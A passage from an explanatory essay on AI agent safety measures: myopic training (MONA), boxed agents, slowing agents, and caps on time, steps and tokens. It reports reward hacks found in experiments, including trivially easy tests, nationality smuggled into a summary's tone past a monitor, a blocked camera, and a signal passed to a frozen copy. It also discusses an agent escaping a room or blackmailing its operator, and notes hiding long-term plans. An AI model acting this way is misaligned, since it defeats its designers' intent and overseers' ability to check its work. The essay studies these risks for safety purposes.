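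To prevent this, the agent favours models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that a model needs more memory to track events outside the room as well. From this, they prove that a strong enough penalty on memory makes it very likely that the agent will eventually settle on a harmless model. The proof covers only the long run, but they argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

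The agent might also blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could leave and do nothing. A more ordinary problem is that the agent may give persuasive but wrong answers, because its reward depends on convincing the operator.

No computer could run the agent as specified, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. The room also rules out most of the work companies want from agents. An adviser could work inside it, but the booking agent could not, because it has to change a live website.

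### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to get useful long-term behaviour from short-sighted training. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It leaves out later rewards and trains the agent to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. Filan (2025), who interviewed co-author David Lindner, describes this as judging actions by a human's sense of whether they are generally good. The agent can learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why that step is useful.

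MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks need several steps, with an early step setting up a later one. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks that allowed these multi-step hacks.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but very easy tests | To write code that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
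| Remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide using the new version | To hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | To decide about as well as possible without the nationality |
| Push one box into a hole, watched by a camera | To block the camera and push in a second box | To push in one box and leave the camera alone |

The first two tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the loan task, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor checking for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing.

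In these two tasks, both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that under MONA, rewards from the second step couldn't influence what the model learned to do in the first. MONA therefore prevented the hacks without anyone having to detect them.

Approval must come from a prediction, not from the actual result. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The hack returned because the agent learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary.

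MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, and give a single web request as an example of a natural step. The PocketOS deletion was a single request. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step must be safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable damage, but for a very capable AI, nobody knows how small that is. If a step lasts a fixed amount of clock time, a faster agent can do more in each step, which makes it harder to keep steps small enough. If a step ends with each response, MONA still optimizes only one step ahead when the agent runs at 100 times the speed.

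Training with approval may also produce the long-term goals that a short horizon was supposed to prevent. Carlsmith considers a model that developers reward for actions that seem likely to raise a company's profits over several years. The model might learn to please the people judging it, or come to care about long-term profit itself. Judgements about the future are also imprecise, so developers could instil a slightly different long-term goal without noticing. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid multi-step hacks, though it removes one incentive for them.

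### What approval costs when steps are fast

MONA needs approval during training, not every time the finished agent acts, so approval can be slow. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could even use a research project to evaluate a step. But the total time grows with the number of steps. If training takes a million steps and a person spends one minute judging each, the judgements take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, however fast the agent runs.

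Developers could instead train a program to imitate the overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this on the camera task. In data from the original project, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time. MONA with perfect approval led to no hacking and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced perfect approval with simple learned classifiers, the best run still had no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

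Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The learned approval might have kept the agent safe, or it might have been too weak to teach it anything. The best run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training could improve the agent's behaviour or bring the hacking back.

A company could also require approval while the agent is working, but this would slow a fast agent far more than a slow one. In the earlier loop model, an agent with a speed ratio of 100 completes 156 software loops an hour if each needs half an hour of human-speed thought and a 5-second wait. If a person spends a minute approving each loop, the agent completes only 43 an hour and spends over 70% of its time waiting for approval. At human speed, the same check would lengthen each loop by about 3%. The company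 would therefore gain the most speed from dropping the check when the agent had become too fast for people to follow without it.

### Running the agent more slowly

Another option is to slow the agent down, which leaves its abilities unchanged but gives people more time to respond. A small experiment with StarCraft II, a strategy game that doesn't pause for its players, shows how much difference this can make. A programmer had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, play against the game's easiest built-in opponent. The model normally took about six seconds to respond, and the programmer added delays to that.

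| Response time | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10 |
| Twice as long | 10 |
| Three times as long | 9 |
| Four times as long | 7 |
| Five times as long | 2 |
| Six times as long | 0 |

The slowed model still made sensible decisions, but too late. Slowing an agent can therefore take away much of its advantage over opponents, though it would also make the agent worse at useful work that depends on quick responses. A slow agent with unlimited time could still carry out a long plan, so people have to use the extra time to check what it is doing.

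In the earlier threshold model, slowing an agent down reduces its reasons to seek power if its horizon is fixed in clock time, because a slower agent needs a longer clock-time horizon before seeking power is worthwhile. If the horizon is fixed in subjective time or in steps, slowing the agent down can increase those reasons, because the same horizon then covers more clock time.

### Capping time, steps and computation together

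Developers can set limits in several units and end a run when it reaches any one of them. Suppose a run is limited to ten minutes, 60 steps and 60,000 tokens, with all helpers sharing the same budget. At its original speed, the agent takes a 500-token step every ten seconds. The table shows which limit ends the run.

| How the agent works | When the run ends | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | After 10 minutes | Time and steps |
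| 100 times faster | After 6 seconds | Steps |
| 100 times faster, with 5,000 tokens per step | After 12 seconds | Tokens |
| 100 times faster, waiting five minutes for a reply after each step | After 10 minutes | Time |

The limits also have to cover how soon one run can follow another. If a new run starts as soon as the last one ends, the agent in the second row can complete 14,400 runs, or 864,000 steps, in a day. Requiring runs to start at least ten minutes apart limits it to 8,640 steps a day, the same as at its original speed.

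These caps are deadlines, so they don't change what the agent cares about, and they can't stop a single destructive request. But they do prevent a hardware upgrade from giving the agent 100 times as many steps before anyone looks at its work.

### Can agents with short horizons do long jobs?

One objection to all these limits is that people want AI to do long jobs. A company that restricts its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an agent with ordinary training. Their example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. One of its best moves looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. They regard MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for today's.

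Carlsmith observes that developers don't have time to train an agent by letting it run a business for a year, rewarding it for the profit and repeating this many times. Making the agent faster wouldn't help much, because a year's profit still takes a year to arrive. For jobs this long, developers might instead build a system from several models without training any of them directly on the final result.

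Advocates of short horizons similarly suggest dividing long jobs into small parts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) recommends making the parts as small as possible, so that an agent can concentrate on one step and make fewer mistakes. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, an agent can make only about seven uncorrected errors in every ten million steps.

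Dividing a task into small parts helps because someone can check each part before the next begins. Without these checks, a mistake in one part can spoil those that follow, which *COALESCE* (2025) identifies as a main challenge in dividing up work. For a fast agent, however, the checks could take longer than the work itself.

The reply is convincing for jobs with clear parts. Agents could port a large program one file at a time and run tests after each file. It is less convincing for the jobs that METR counts as long, such as debugging a complicated system. A series of agents could still do this work in short runs if each left notes for the next, but the notes might contain a long-term plan that no single agent had.

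Someone also has to divide the job and combine the results. If a person or a simple program that people can read does this, each agent can keep a short horizon. But a person would become a bottleneck as the agents got faster, giving the company a reason to use another AI to coordinate them. If the company then trained that AI on the success of the whole job, it would be training the agent with the most control over the work to have a long horizon.
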